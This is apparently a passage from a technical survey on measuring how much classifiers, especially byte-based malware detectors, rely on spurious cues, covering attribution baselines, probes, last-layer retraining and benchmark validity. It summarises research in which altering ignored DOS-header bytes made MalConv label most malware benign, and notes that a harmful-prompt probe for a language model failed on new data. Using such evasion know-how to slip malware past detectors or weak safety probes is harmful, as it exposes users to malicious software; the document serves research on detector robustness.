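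In *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019) considered two baselines for MalConv, a file of zero-valued bytes and an empty file, which MalConv represents with a special padding symbol. They chose the empty file because MalConv gave the file of zeros a 20 percent probability of being malware.

The choice of baseline can change whether a detector appears to rely on slack bytes, which are often zeros. A slack byte of zero gets no attribution when the baseline is all zero bytes, because it matches the baseline, but it can get a large attribution when the baseline is the empty file.

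*Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification* (Coull and Gardner, 2019) uses a related method, GradientSHAP, which averages over many baselines, in this case drawn from 4,000 real programs. Bytes that are the same in all of these programs get no attribution, so the results show what distinguishes a file from other programs rather than from an empty file.

### What byte-based detectors respond to

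To turn attributions into a score, an evaluator can calculate the share that falls in spurious regions:

spurious share = Σ |*a*ᵢ| over spurious regions / Σ |*a*ᵢ| over the whole input

Demetrio and colleagues did something similar for MalConv. They added up the attributions in each part of a malware sample and scaled the totals so that their absolute values summed to 1. They kept the signs, so evidence for and against malware within a region could cancel out. The code section had a large total, but the main headers outweighed it. Some bytes of the DOS header also received attribution, although Windows ignores nearly all of that header.

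They then used an algorithm to alter the 58 bytes of the DOS header that Windows ignores, choosing values that would lower MalConv's malware score. MalConv then classified 52 of 60 malware samples as benign. This shows that MalConv's output depends on these bytes and is vulnerable to adversarial changes to them. It doesn't show how much MalConv relies on ordinary DOS headers, because the algorithm chose the values to fool it.

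Coull and Gardner studied a deeper network that reads the first 100 KB of a file, and calculated attributions for six files from the WannaCry, NotPetya and BadRabbit ransomware attacks. Strong signs of malware included a checksum of zero and the absence of the directory that signed programs contain. Names of imported functions were also important. A Rich Header suggested that a file was benign, probably because only Microsoft's linker adds one and a fair amount of malware is built with other tools. Sequences of machine instructions activated the network's first layer but were not among the features with the strongest attributions for the final prediction.

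Coull and Gardner saw these results as encouraging, because experts use many of the same features when they design detectors by hand. They contrasted these features with the largely meaningless ones that Demetrio and colleagues had found in MalConv. But a malware writer can correct a checksum without changing what the program does, so a checksum is spurious if the goal is to recognize malicious behaviour. The two teams therefore differ partly in what they count as a good feature.

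Results can also differ between networks with the same basic design. Coull and Gardner trained three such networks, varying the training data and the use of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Two of the networks treated a zero checksum as a sign of malware, while the one with dropout treated a nonzero checksum as a sign of benign software. An attribution score for one trained network therefore may not hold for others of the same type.

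### A reliance score for Windows malware detectors

Perasso and colleagues turned this kind of analysis into a single score for each detector. They used the empty file as the baseline and averaged the gradient over 50 points. They tested 210 malicious files, 30 from each of seven categories such as ransomware and keyloggers, and 210 benign files from Windows 11. They compared MalConv with BBDNN, a network of the type that Coull and Gardner studied. Both detectors were trained on the EMBER dataset.

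Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Set four running totals to zero, for the code section, the DOS header, the slack bytes and the overlay.
2. Take the first program and calculate its attributions with integrated gradients.
3. Square the attributions and add them up over the whole file. Divide 1 by this sum and by the number of programs to get a weight, η.
4. Add up the squared attributions in each of the four regions, multiply each sum by η, and add the results to the running totals.
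5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other programs.
6. Subtract the final totals for the DOS header, slack bytes and overlay from the total for the code.

Each total is an average share of the squared attribution:

*r*(region) = (1/*n*) Σ over programs of (Σ *a*ᵢ² in the region / Σ *a*ᵢ² in the whole file)

score = *r*(code) − *r*(DOS header) − *r*(slack bytes) − *r*(overlay)

Malware often renames or removes the usual ".text" section, so the algorithm counts the first executable section as code. Squaring prevents positive and negative attributions from cancelling, but it gives large values much more weight. If 100 bytes of code each have an attribution of 0.01 and one header byte has 0.2, the header byte has 17 percent of the total attribution but 80 percent of the squared total.

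The score can range from −1 to 1. It leaves out the main headers, the imports and all other data, so a positive score does not mean that most of the relevance goes to the important features, although Perasso and colleagues interpret it that way. For example, a detector with 30 percent of its squared attribution in the code, 10 percent in slack bytes and 60 percent in the headers would score 0.2.

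The table shows their results, with two columns added. "Rest of file" is what remains after the four measured regions, assuming they do not overlap, and "Difference" is the code share minus the three spurious shares.

| Model and files | DOS header | Slack bytes | Code | Overlay | Rest of file | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, benign | 0.0493 | 0.2567 | 0.5388 | 0 | 0.1552 | 0.2328 |
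| MalConv, malicious | 0.0705 | 0.0911 | 0.5111 | 0 | 0.3273 | 0.3495 |
| BBDNN, benign | 0.0228 | 0.4082 | 0.4802 | 0 | 0.0888 | 0.0492 |
| BBDNN, malicious | 0.0273 | 0.1117 | 0.5529 | 0 | 0.3081 | 0.4139 |

Perasso and colleagues report overall scores of 0.2939 for MalConv and 0.2502 for BBDNN. They conclude that both detectors rely mostly on code but also considerably on slack bytes and the DOS header.

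### Problems with the scores

The reported scores do not match the table. The algorithm weights every program equally, and the malicious and benign files were equal in number, so each score should be the average of the differences for the two classes. That gives about 0.291 for MalConv and 0.232 for BBDNN. The gap for BBDNN is much too large to be a rounding error. The scores would match if malware made up about 52 percent of the files for MalConv and 55 percent for BBDNN. Perhaps the calculation left out some benign files, but Perasso and colleagues do not mention this.

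MalConv scores higher overall with either set of figures, but both models' scores differ greatly between benign and malicious files. On benign files, BBDNN's code share of 0.480 is barely above its combined spurious share of 0.431. On malicious files, BBDNN scores higher than MalConv. The overall ranking therefore depends on the mix of files, and BBDNN would score higher if more than about 74 percent were malware. If only 1 percent were malware, which is closer to ordinary use, MalConv would score 0.23 and BBDNN 0.05.

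The detectors also read different amounts of each file. According to Perasso and colleagues, 283 of the 420 files exceeded BBDNN's 100 KB limit, and 100 exceeded MalConv's 1 MB limit. The overlay comes at the end of a file, so the detectors could not have read it in many of these, and other files may not have had one. The zeros for the overlay are therefore weak evidence that either detector would ignore an overlay it could read.

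Larger regions tend to collect more attribution, as Perasso and colleagues acknowledge. If every byte received the same attribution, a region's share of the attribution would equal its share of the bytes. Conversely, a small region's share can look negligible even when it is high for the region's size. The DOS header and stub rarely take up more than 300 bytes, or 0.3 percent of BBDNN's window, but they receive 2 to 3 percent of the squared attribution. At 300 bytes in a file that fills the window, that is roughly eight times their share of the bytes. Reporting each region's share of the attribution alongside its share of the bytes would make the results easier to interpret.

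Another weakness is that the benign files all came from one Windows installation and so probably have similar layouts. Slack bytes received much more attribution in benign files than in malicious ones. This could be because the detectors treat unused space as a sign of benign software, or because these Windows files have more slack than most programs. Testing benign software from many developers would help to separate the two explanations.

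Perasso and colleagues treat any nonzero attribution in a spurious region as confirmation of a spurious correlation. This is too strong when the baseline is the empty file. If every program contained the same DOS message, the message could not help a detector distinguish malware from benign software. But it could still get a large attribution by raising or lowering every program's score, much as the constant *b* does in a linear detector.

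### Whether explanations reveal a hidden shortcut

Perasso and colleagues decided in advance which regions were spurious. Attribution would be more useful if it could also reveal shortcuts that nobody suspects. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests this with planted shortcuts, which are spurious features that researchers add to training data so that they know what a model relies on.

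They used X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. In each dataset, they added a cue (a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To check that a model relied on the cue, they added it to test images that the model had assigned to other classes, and counted how many the model then assigned to the cue's class. They called a model spurious if more than 85 percent switched, and normal if fewer than 10 percent did for every cue and class.

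They then compared attribution maps, which show the attribution of each pixel, using a similarity score that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. They call scores of 0.2 to 0.4 weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The "ideal map" in the table highlights only the cue. These results are for integrated gradients, one of four attribution methods they tested.

| Maps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
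|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Normal model on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Spurious and normal models on untagged images | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Spurious model on blurred images, and the ideal map | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.31 |

The maps often highlighted the tag when a model relied on it, but they also highlighted it when a model did not. For the dog photographs, the scores of 0.79 and 0.77 are too close to tell the two models apart. Such false alarms are a serious problem for region scores, because a detector could get a high spurious share without relying on the region. The maps were much worse at showing reliance on blur, which has no distinct shape to highlight.

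The third row represents a user who does not know about the tag and looks only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this user. For integrated gradients, this row is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the two models' maps were only weakly similar on their scale. But a user would normally have just one model, and a difference from another model's map does not identify the problem. It would help to know how much maps differ between two normal models.

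Their user study is more direct. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. They warned some participants about possible spurious cues and not others. Some saw no explanation, while others saw one of three kinds:

- SmoothGrad maps, an attribution method that averages gradients over noisy copies of an image.
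- TCAV scores, which measure how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user chooses, such as a tag.
- The training images with the most influence on a prediction.

For spurious models, the median rating without explanations was 4, whether or not participants had been warned. SmoothGrad maps lowered it to 3 in both groups, so they may have made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Only participants who had been warned and saw TCAV scores tended to reject spurious models, with a median rating of 2. TCAV requires someone to suggest the cue first, so it does not help with unknown shortcuts.

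Adebayo and colleagues recommend using attribution to confirm a suspicion about a visible cue. The evaluator should calculate attributions on inputs that contain the cue, for the class that the cue accompanies. For malware, that would mean choosing files with the suspected cue rather than averaging over all files.

### Comparing attributions across models

A reference model can help deal with false alarms. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduced OSCAR, which compares the attributions of three models. The first is the model under test. The second was trained on the same task, but with data in which the suspected attribute was balanced across labels. The third predicts the attribute itself, such as a patient's sex.

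OSCAR divides each image into regions, averages the attribution in each one and ranks the regions. Taking the mean prevents large regions from dominating just because of their size. For each model, OSCAR then takes the median rank of every region over all test images. Finally, it calculates a partial correlation:

ρ = corr(*e*(test), *e*(attribute))

Here *e*(test) and *e*(attribute) are the parts of the two models' rankings that a linear regression on the balanced model's ranking does not explain. A high value means that where the tested model's ranking differs from the balanced model's, it tends to rank the same regions higher as the model that predicts the attribute does.

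Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on celebrity photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans. In the first two datasets, only 50 of the 10,000 training images went against the planted correlation. For two types of network, the partial correlations were 0.96 and 0.85 on the photographs and 0.91 and 0.79 on the X-rays. When they increased the conflicting images to 40 percent of the training data, the partial correlations fell to around zero on the X-rays and became negative on the photographs. The score therefore changes with the strength of the planted correlation, which is good evidence for OSCAR. The results were also stable when they retrained the models from different random starting points.

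They also used OSCAR's maps to weaken the tested model's internal features from shortcut regions and strengthen those from task regions. For one network on the photographs, this raised worst-group accuracy from 21 to 75 percent. When they moved the map's values to the wrong places, accuracy stayed at 21 percent on average. On the X-rays, the method raised worst-group accuracy only from 26 to 30 percent for one network and slightly lowered it for the other.

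In their later study of five image datasets, Achara and colleagues note that OSCAR's averages can hide a shortcut that appears in different places or only in some images, so they made a separate map for each image and grouped similar maps. They also note that a region can contribute to the correlation because both models give it unusually little attribution. A bright area on the map is therefore not always one that the tested model uses.

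That study tested the maps by covering one eighth of each image. Covering the regions linked to the task usually reduced accuracy more than covering random regions. Covering the regions linked to the shortcut often left accuracy unchanged or improved it, but did not consistently narrow the gap between the best and worst groups. If these regions contained most of the shortcut, we would expect covering them to narrow the gap. Achara and colleagues caution that covering part of an image creates unfamiliar inputs, so this result does not settle whether the maps are right.

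Researchers could adapt OSCAR to packing by training a balanced detector and a model that recognizes packed files, and using the parts of a program as regions. But OSCAR assumes that regions correspond across inputs, and packers can change a program's sections. There would also be few regions to compare. With ten, for example, a partial correlation would have to exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the 5 percent level.

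### When attribution is evidence of reliance

For a linear detector such as Drebin, attribution and intervention agree. If the baseline is an app with none of the features, the attribution of each feature present in an app is its weight, and removing that feature from the app's feature list changes the score by the same amount. Attribution therefore measures the detector's reliance on the feature for that app, as long as the features can change independently.

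A large attribution to a cue is reasonable evidence that a neural network relies on it if the evaluator chose the cue in advance and the same method gives it much less attribution in a model known to ignore it. Without that comparison, a large attribution is a reason to run an intervention, since it may only reflect the baseline, the size of the region or the method's tendency to highlight certain patterns.

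A suitable baseline can combine attribution with intervention. An evaluator can replace a benign file's slack bytes with those of a malicious file and use the result as the baseline. Only the changed bytes can then receive attribution, and by completeness their attributions must add up to the change in the detector's output. The total therefore measures the effect of swapping the slack bytes, while the individual attributions suggest which of those bytes mattered. Doing this for the files that Perasso and colleagues used would show whether BBDNN's large slack share on benign files reflects reliance on what those bytes contain.

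A small attribution is harder to interpret. MalConv keeps only each filter's strongest response across the file. If the same cue appears in two places, the weaker copy may get no attribution, even though MalConv would use it if the stronger one were missing. Changing both copies together would reveal the reliance that the attributions miss.

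## What the model encodes and what it uses

Attribution divides a prediction among the parts of the input, but researchers can also examine the steps between the input and the prediction. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers, called activations, from the output of the layer before. The last layer of a classifier usually computes a weighted sum of the activations it receives, much as Drebin does with its features. A cue can affect the prediction only if the activations contain some information about it, but finding that information does not prove that the cue has an effect.

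A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from a network's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its limits for language models. To test whether a malware detector encodes packing, an evaluator would run packed and unpacked files through the detector, record the activations at one layer and train a probe to predict which files are packed. If the probe does well on new files, the layer encodes packing or something correlated with it.

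Suppose *c* measures how suspicious a file's code is, and *s* is 1 for packed files and −1 for others. A detector's last layer receives two activations:

*h*₁ = *c* + *s* and *h*₂ = *c* − *s*

A probe that computes *h*₁ − *h*₂ = 2*s* identifies every packed file. But if the detector's score is *h*₁ + *h*₂ = 2*c*, the two traces of packing cancel out, so packing has no effect on the score. If the score were *h*₁ + 0.5*h*₂ = 1.5*c* + 0.5*s*, packing would raise it, and the probe would be just as accurate. We therefore can't tell from probe accuracy whether a detector relies on packing.

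Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found the same problem in trained networks. They trained some language inference models on MNLI sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task, and others on the same number of ordinary pairs. They then used probes to predict whether a sentence's main verb was in the past or present tense. For one type of network, the probe was 82.8 percent accurate on the past-tense models and 82.9 percent on the ordinary ones, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

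Much of this information came from the models' initial word representations. When the models learned these from scratch, the two figures fell to 63.1 and 63.8 percent. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative probe result can be more informative than a positive one, since networks can encode properties they don't need. Even a negative result is not conclusive, because a simple probe may miss information that the network encodes in a complicated way.

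A model can also encode core information without using it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined cases where a language model had answered incorrectly. In one test with about 50 possible answers, a probe of the final layer predicted the correct answer in 73.9 percent of these cases.

### Probes that learn the wrong feature

A probe can also rely on spurious features. If most of the packed files in its training data are malware, it can partly predict packing from signs of malicious behaviour. Kumar and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the activations include a feature that identifies the concept perfectly. Their proof covers linear probes that maximize the margin, which is the distance from the boundary between the classes to the nearest examples.

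A hypothetical detector has one activation, *t*, for malicious code and another, *p*, for packing. It flags a file if *t* is positive, so it does not use *p*.

| File | *t* | *p* | *t* after removing "packing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packed malware | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Packed benign program | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Unpacked benign program | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Unpacked malware | 1 | −3 | 2 |

A probe that uses only *p* separates packed from unpacked files with a margin of 1. A probe that gives *t* and *p* equal weight also separates them, with a margin of about 1.41, the largest possible. Training therefore favours the second probe, although *t* has nothing to do with packing. Including *t* widens the margin because *t* and *p* have the same sign in the files closest to the boundary.

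This matters for methods that use probes to remove a concept from a network. Null-space projection trains a probe and deletes the direction it uses from the activations. In the example, the deletion replaces *t* with (*t* − *p*)/2. The detector can no longer distinguish packed malware from unpacked benign programs, and its score now depends on packing. The method usually repeats this step several times, and here a second round would delete everything left.

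Kumar and colleagues tested this on four text datasets. For MNLI, the task was to recognize contradictions and the concept was whether negation words were present. They trained a clean classifier only on examples without negation, then trained probes on datasets that differed in how often the concept label matched the task label. When the labels matched half the time, they were uncorrelated and the probe was about 50 percent accurate, which correctly suggested that the classifier did not encode negation. The probe's accuracy rose with the correlation. If the labels match in 80 percent of cases, a probe can be 80 percent accurate by predicting the task label alone.

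Removing a concept should not affect a classifier that doesn't use it. But whenever the concept and the label were correlated, null-space projection eventually reduced the clean MNLI classifier to 50 percent accuracy, no better than guessing. On two Twitter datasets, accuracy fell below 60 percent. Stopping early did not solve this. On the artificial sentences where length was the cue and matched the label 80 percent of the time, accuracy began to drop only after the classifier had become more reliant on length. By then, changing the length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

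An alternative, adversarial removal, trains the network so that a probe cannot recover the concept. It lowered the spuriousness score on MNLI, but left it well above zero, and did not lower it significantly on the other three datasets. It also made some clean classifiers start to use the concept.

These results undermine amnesic probing, in which researchers conclude that a model uses a concept if removing the concept lowers the model's accuracy. This test would have wrongly indicated that the clean classifiers used the concept being tested. For ordinary probes, a partial remedy is training and testing on data where the concept and the task label are unrelated. For a packing probe, the share of malware would have to be the same among packed and unpacked files. Other properties that accompany packing could still distort the probe's results.

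Probes also need testing on data from new sources. *False Sense of Security* (2025) describes a probe that recognized harmful prompts from the activations of the language model Gemma-3-27B. The probe was 100 percent accurate on data like its training data, but 16.5 and 21.7 percent accurate on two other collections of harmful prompts. It had probably learned patterns specific to its training data.

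### Retraining only the last layer

A probe can also predict the task label itself. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used this to find out whether networks with poor worst-group accuracy had learned the core features:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on data with a spurious correlation.
2. Discard the last layer and keep all the others fixed.
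3. Train a new last layer on held-out data with equal numbers from each group.

| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments (toxic online comments) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Only the last layer changed, so any improvement must come from information already in the activations. If accuracy on the worst group recovers, the network had encoded the core features but given them too little weight.

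The Waterbirds network may have learned some of the bird features during pretraining on ImageNet. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks without pretraining. Each picture had a simple handwritten digit in the top half as the cue and a harder image in the bottom half as the core feature. When the digit always matched the label in training, worst-group accuracy was 0 percent. Retraining the last layer raised this accuracy to a high level when the bottom image was another digit or an item of clothing, but not when it was a car or truck.

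Last-layer retraining can fail for several reasons. The network may never have learned the core features, or it may have encoded them in an earlier layer and lost them before the last one. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024) therefore extends the method to features from all layers. The retraining data may also be the cause. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that retraining did not improve on ordinary training when the held-out data had the same group proportions as the training data. An evaluator who used such data could wrongly conclude that the core features were missing.

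Recovery can also be misleading. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied last-layer retraining to images of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign training images, and none of the malignant ones, showed a coloured patch stuck to the skin.

| Group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
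| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The original worst group improved by 21 points, but this is weak evidence that the network had relied on patches. If it had used patches as a sign of a benign lesion, we would expect it to miss more malignant lesions with patches than without, but it missed about the same share of both. Benign images made up 88 percent of the training data but half of the retraining data, so much of the improvement may have come from the network becoming more likely to label any lesion malignant. That would also explain why accuracy fell on benign lesions without patches. Comparing the retrained network with the original at a lower threshold for malignancy would help separate the two effects.

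Le and colleagues had to make the malignant images with patches by pasting the patches in. The original network may not have responded to pasted patches as it did to real ones, and the new last layer may have learned to tell the two kinds apart. They also found neurons with large weights in the retrained network that responded to the lesion when it appeared alone but to the patch when there was one. This suggests that the network still relied on patches to some extent, but the evidence is a few activation maps, which Le and colleagues acknowledge may be inaccurate.

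### Swapping blocks of layers

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much each part of a network contributes to a shortcut. They trained one network on clean data, where the cue was unrelated to the label, and another on skewed data, where the cue nearly always matched it. They tested both on clean data and defined shortcut learning as the difference in error:

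shortcut learning = error of the skewed network − error of the clean network

They also trained hybrid networks, in which some blocks of layers learned from clean data and the others from skewed data. The hybrids give two measures for the early blocks:

- **Encoding** is the error of the skewed network minus the error of a hybrid with clean early blocks and skewed later ones. It measures how much the early blocks encourage the later ones to use the cue.
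- **Forgetting** is the error of a hybrid with skewed early blocks and clean later ones, minus the error of the clean network. It measures how much core information the early blocks have lost.

Suppose the clean network has an error rate of 4 percent and the skewed one 24 percent, a rise of 20 points. If the first hybrid has an error rate of 9 percent, encoding in the early blocks accounts for 15 points, or 75 percent of the rise. If the second has an error rate of 6 percent, forgetting accounts for 2 points, or 10 percent. The shares come from different hybrids, so they don't have to add up to 100 percent.

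Tsoy and Konstantinov trained each hybrid in parallel with a complete network so that the hybrid's blocks could adapt to one another gradually. They used four types of network, each divided into six blocks, and three image datasets. The cues were a handwritten digit in the corner of CIFAR-10's everyday pictures, the background in Waterbirds, and gender in CelebA. The table shows how much each part of ResNet-18 added to the total when the cue matched the label in almost all of the skewed data.

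| Dataset and measure | Blocks 1–3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, encoding | 39.0% | 45.6% | 15.7% | 0.1% |
| Waterbirds, encoding | 37.3% | 27.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| CelebA, encoding | 6.7% | 23.0% | 64.5% | 6.2% |
| CIFAR-10, forgetting | 2.9% | 2.0% | 19.3% | 76.1% |
| Waterbirds, forgetting | 2.2% | 2.5% | 28.6% | 67.0% |
| CelebA, forgetting | 0.9% | 3.3% | 15.9% | 80.2% |

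Most encoding happened before the last layer, and most forgetting happened in it. The digit affected earlier blocks than gender did, perhaps because the digit is a simpler pattern. No single block explained the whole rise in error. When Tsoy and Konstantinov tested the blocks of ResNet-18 one at a time on CIFAR-10, the encoding shares added up to about 144 percent and the forgetting shares to about 11 percent, so the effect of one block depends heavily on the others.

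On Waterbirds, ResNet-18's error rose from 2.1 percent with clean training data to 18.2 percent with skewed data. When only the last layer was trained on clean data, the error was about 7.4 percent. That removed two thirds of the rise, so most of the core information was still available to the last layer, and "forgetting" is a misleading name for this part of the rise. This agrees with the results of Kirichenko and colleagues. The remaining third is better evidence that the earlier blocks had lost something.

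In a regression, the two measures also helped predict which blocks would benefit from a higher or lower learning rate, or from freezing the other blocks. They did not significantly predict the effect of changing weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's weights small.

### Access and use with malware detectors

These methods require more access than most of the other scores do. A probe needs files labelled for the cue and the detector's activations on them. Last-layer retraining also needs enough files from every group, including rare ones such as packed benign programs. Block swapping needs the whole training procedure and a clean version of the training data. It trains new networks, so it measures how a type of network learns from a dataset rather than how much an existing detector relies on a cue. An evaluator who can see only a commercial product's verdicts can't use any of these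 methods.

Kaya and colleagues used a probe to identify the sandbox from a malware detector's internal representations. The probe's high accuracy showed that the detector encoded the trace's origin, but not that the detector's verdicts depended on that information. Coull and Gardner also studied a detector's activations, but without training a probe. No published study seems to have applied last-layer retraining or block swapping to a malware detector.

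Last-layer retraining would be the easier of the two to try. Researchers could keep MalConv's earlier layers fixed and retrain its last layer on equal numbers of packed and unpacked malware and benign programs. If the retrained model caught more unpacked malware and wrongly flagged fewer packed benign programs, a change in the detection threshold could not explain both improvements.

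## Whether the scores measure reliance

Nobody knows how much a classifier trained on ordinary data relies on a cue, so there is no true value to check a score against. Researchers instead plant a spurious cue that matches the label in a chosen share of the training examples, then train several models that should rely on it to different degrees. A valid score should be high for models that rely heavily on the cue, lower for models trained to avoid it, and near zero for a cue that the models never learned.

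### Planted cues on ships

Mohammad and Younis ran this kind of test on HullProbe. They gave pictures of ships a two-class label that depended on the superstructure (the part above the deck), then tinted each hull red or blue. The colour matched the label in 90 percent of the training images and was unrelated to it in the test images. They trained networks in five ways:

- Ordinary training.
- Subsampling, which discards training images until all groups are the same size.
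- JTT ("just train twice"), which trains a second network with extra weight on the images that the first one got wrong.
- Group DRO, which focuses on the group with the highest error.
- Deep feature reweighting (DFR), the last-layer retraining method that Kirichenko and colleagues introduced.

They then recoloured the hulls and calculated the flip rate. In a second experiment, the planted cue was a whole hull from one of two donor ships, and they measured reliance by swapping in the other donor's hull.

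| Training method | Worst-group accuracy, hull colour | Recolour flip rate | Worst-group accuracy, donor hull | Hull-swap flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3% | 38.9% | 19.7% | 56.3% |
| Subsampling | 42.0% | 33.5% | 24.4% | 50.4% |
| JTT | 41.0% | 34.3% | 25.0% | 52.9% |
| Group DRO | 60.0% | 19.6% | 47.1% | 26.9% |
| DFR | 73.0% | 12.0% | 65.3% | 12.3% |

The recolour flip rate had a correlation of −0.97 with worst-group accuracy over 35 combinations of cue, training method and training run. The cues also included a tinted background and a small watermark. For the hull-swap flip rate, the correlation was −0.94 over 45 combinations. These combinations are not independent, because they share cues and methods, but a 95 percent interval that allowed for this was still narrow, from −0.96 to −0.92.

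These high correlations are mainly a sign that the edits worked as intended, because the two scores are almost bound to agree. Recolouring a ship from a majority group turns it into an example of a minority group, so the prediction flips if the network gets the minority version wrong. Suppose a network classified every majority image correctly and 37.3 percent of the images in each minority group. Its flip rate would be (1 − 0.373)/(1 + 0.373), or about 46 percent, not far from the 38.9 percent that Mohammad and Younis measured for ordinary training. The same calculation gives 16 percent for DFR, compared with the measured 12.0 percent.

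Other results depend less on worst-group accuracy. The watermark was too small for the networks to learn, and its flip rate was 8 percent after ordinary training and 2 percent after DFR. Mohammad and Younis also swapped in hulls from a third donor that the networks had never seen, to check whether the score only reflected memory of the two planted hulls. With these hulls, the flip rate fell from 23 percent after ordinary training to 12 percent after DFR. The drop is in the right direction but much smaller than with the planted hulls, where the flip rate fell from 79 to 8 percent in the same experiment.

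The recolouring test was repeated on photographs of cars with three planted cues. Painted bodywork, a tinted background and a watermark matched the label 95, 90 and 85 percent of the time, respectively. After ordinary training, their flip rates were 82, 30 and 5 percent. The flip rates put the cues in the expected order, but the cues also differed in size and position. Planting a cue determines how often it matches the label, but the model's reliance on it still depends on what the model learns. The results therefore support using the flip rate to rank models, but they don't show that a model with twice the flip rate relies on the cue twice as much.

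### From planted cues to natural ones

A planted cue is usually simple and looks much the same in every example. Lynch and colleagues consider ColorMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, too simple to represent the complex backgrounds of real photographs. The same problem would arise with malware. A researcher could plant a fixed string in the slack bytes of most malicious files and remove it with one edit. But packing changes a program's imports, sections and entropy together, so a score that works for the string could still fail for packing.

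HullProbe's results on natural data are harder to interpret for this reason. Mohammad and Younis trained networks to recognize 26 types of ship and measured the hull's share of the total sensitivity, after subtracting the effect of same-type swaps. Five of the alternative training methods used no group labels and left backgrounds unchanged. None of the five lowered the hull's share detectably, though the smallest change Mohammad and Younis could expect to detect was about 0.04. They conclude that a correction needs group labels to reduce reliance on the hull.

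The evidence for this conclusion is incomplete. Mohammad and Younis tested DFR only on the planted cues and its counterpart without group labels only on the natural data, so the comparison changes both the method and the task. They tested JTT on both, and it had little effect on either. The hull is also partly legitimate evidence of a ship's type, so nobody knows how much the share should have fallen. In the planted tests, they checked the flip rate for the whole hull, not the corrected share they report for natural data.

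Corrections that work on planted cues often work less well elsewhere. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) planted correlations in medical data and found that specialized methods clearly beat ordinary training only when the correlation was extreme. Even then, they did much worse than ordinary training on data without the planted cue. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark of ten real-world datasets, where large performance gaps remained even for methods that excelled on synthetic tasks.

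Fomin found something similar with classifiers of malicious prompts. Seven standard corrections changed performance on held-out datasets by −1.75 to +0.7 points, far too little to close the 8.4-point gap for Llama-3.1-8B. The most harmful correction removed the directions in the model's activations that identified the dataset. This suggests that the model represents a prompt's source and its maliciousness in overlapping ways, so removing one damages the other. A planted cue doesn't have to overlap with the core features in this way.

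*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. Methods that use group labels suit simple cues whose link to the label changes sharply, such as the backgrounds in Waterbirds. Subtle changes spread over many features can violate the conditions that make it feasible to remove a spurious correlation. The amount of data also matters. In a test with coloured digits, a model trained in the ordinary way was 13 percentage points less accurate than one trained on grey images when there were 500 training examples, but 3 points less when there were 2,000.

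All of this evidence concerns corrections. A score could accurately measure reliance on a natural cue that no method can remove, but there is little direct evidence that any score does, because the true reliance on a natural cue is unknown.

### Benchmarks that disagree

Researchers usually judge corrections by worst-group accuracy on standard benchmarks, but a method that does well on one benchmark can do badly on another. Bell and colleagues compared published results for 22 methods. DFR, the best method on Waterbirds, was the second worst on NICO++, a set of pictures of objects in settings such as grass or water. Across all the methods, scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated. Scores varied by similar amounts on both, so the disagreement didn't arise because all the methods did equally well on one of them.

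Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a benchmark:

- **ERM failure:** ordinary training produces different accuracies in different groups.
- **Discriminative power:** different methods get different worst-group accuracies.
- **Convergent validity:** the benchmark agrees with similar benchmarks and disagrees with dissimilar ones.

To decide which benchmarks are similar, they use the Bayes factor *K*, which measures how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation:

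*K* = log [P(*Y* | *X*, reweighted model) / P(*Y* | *X*, ordinary model)]

Here *X* and *Y* are the inputs and labels of the worst test group. The reweighted model has the same design as the ordinary one, but training weights each example in inverse proportion to the size of its group. Suppose the ordinary model typically gives the correct label a probability of 0.2 in the worst group, and the reweighted model gives it 0.8. *K* is then log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 per test case, using natural logarithms. A value near 0 means reweighting makes little difference, and a negative value means it makes predictions worse.

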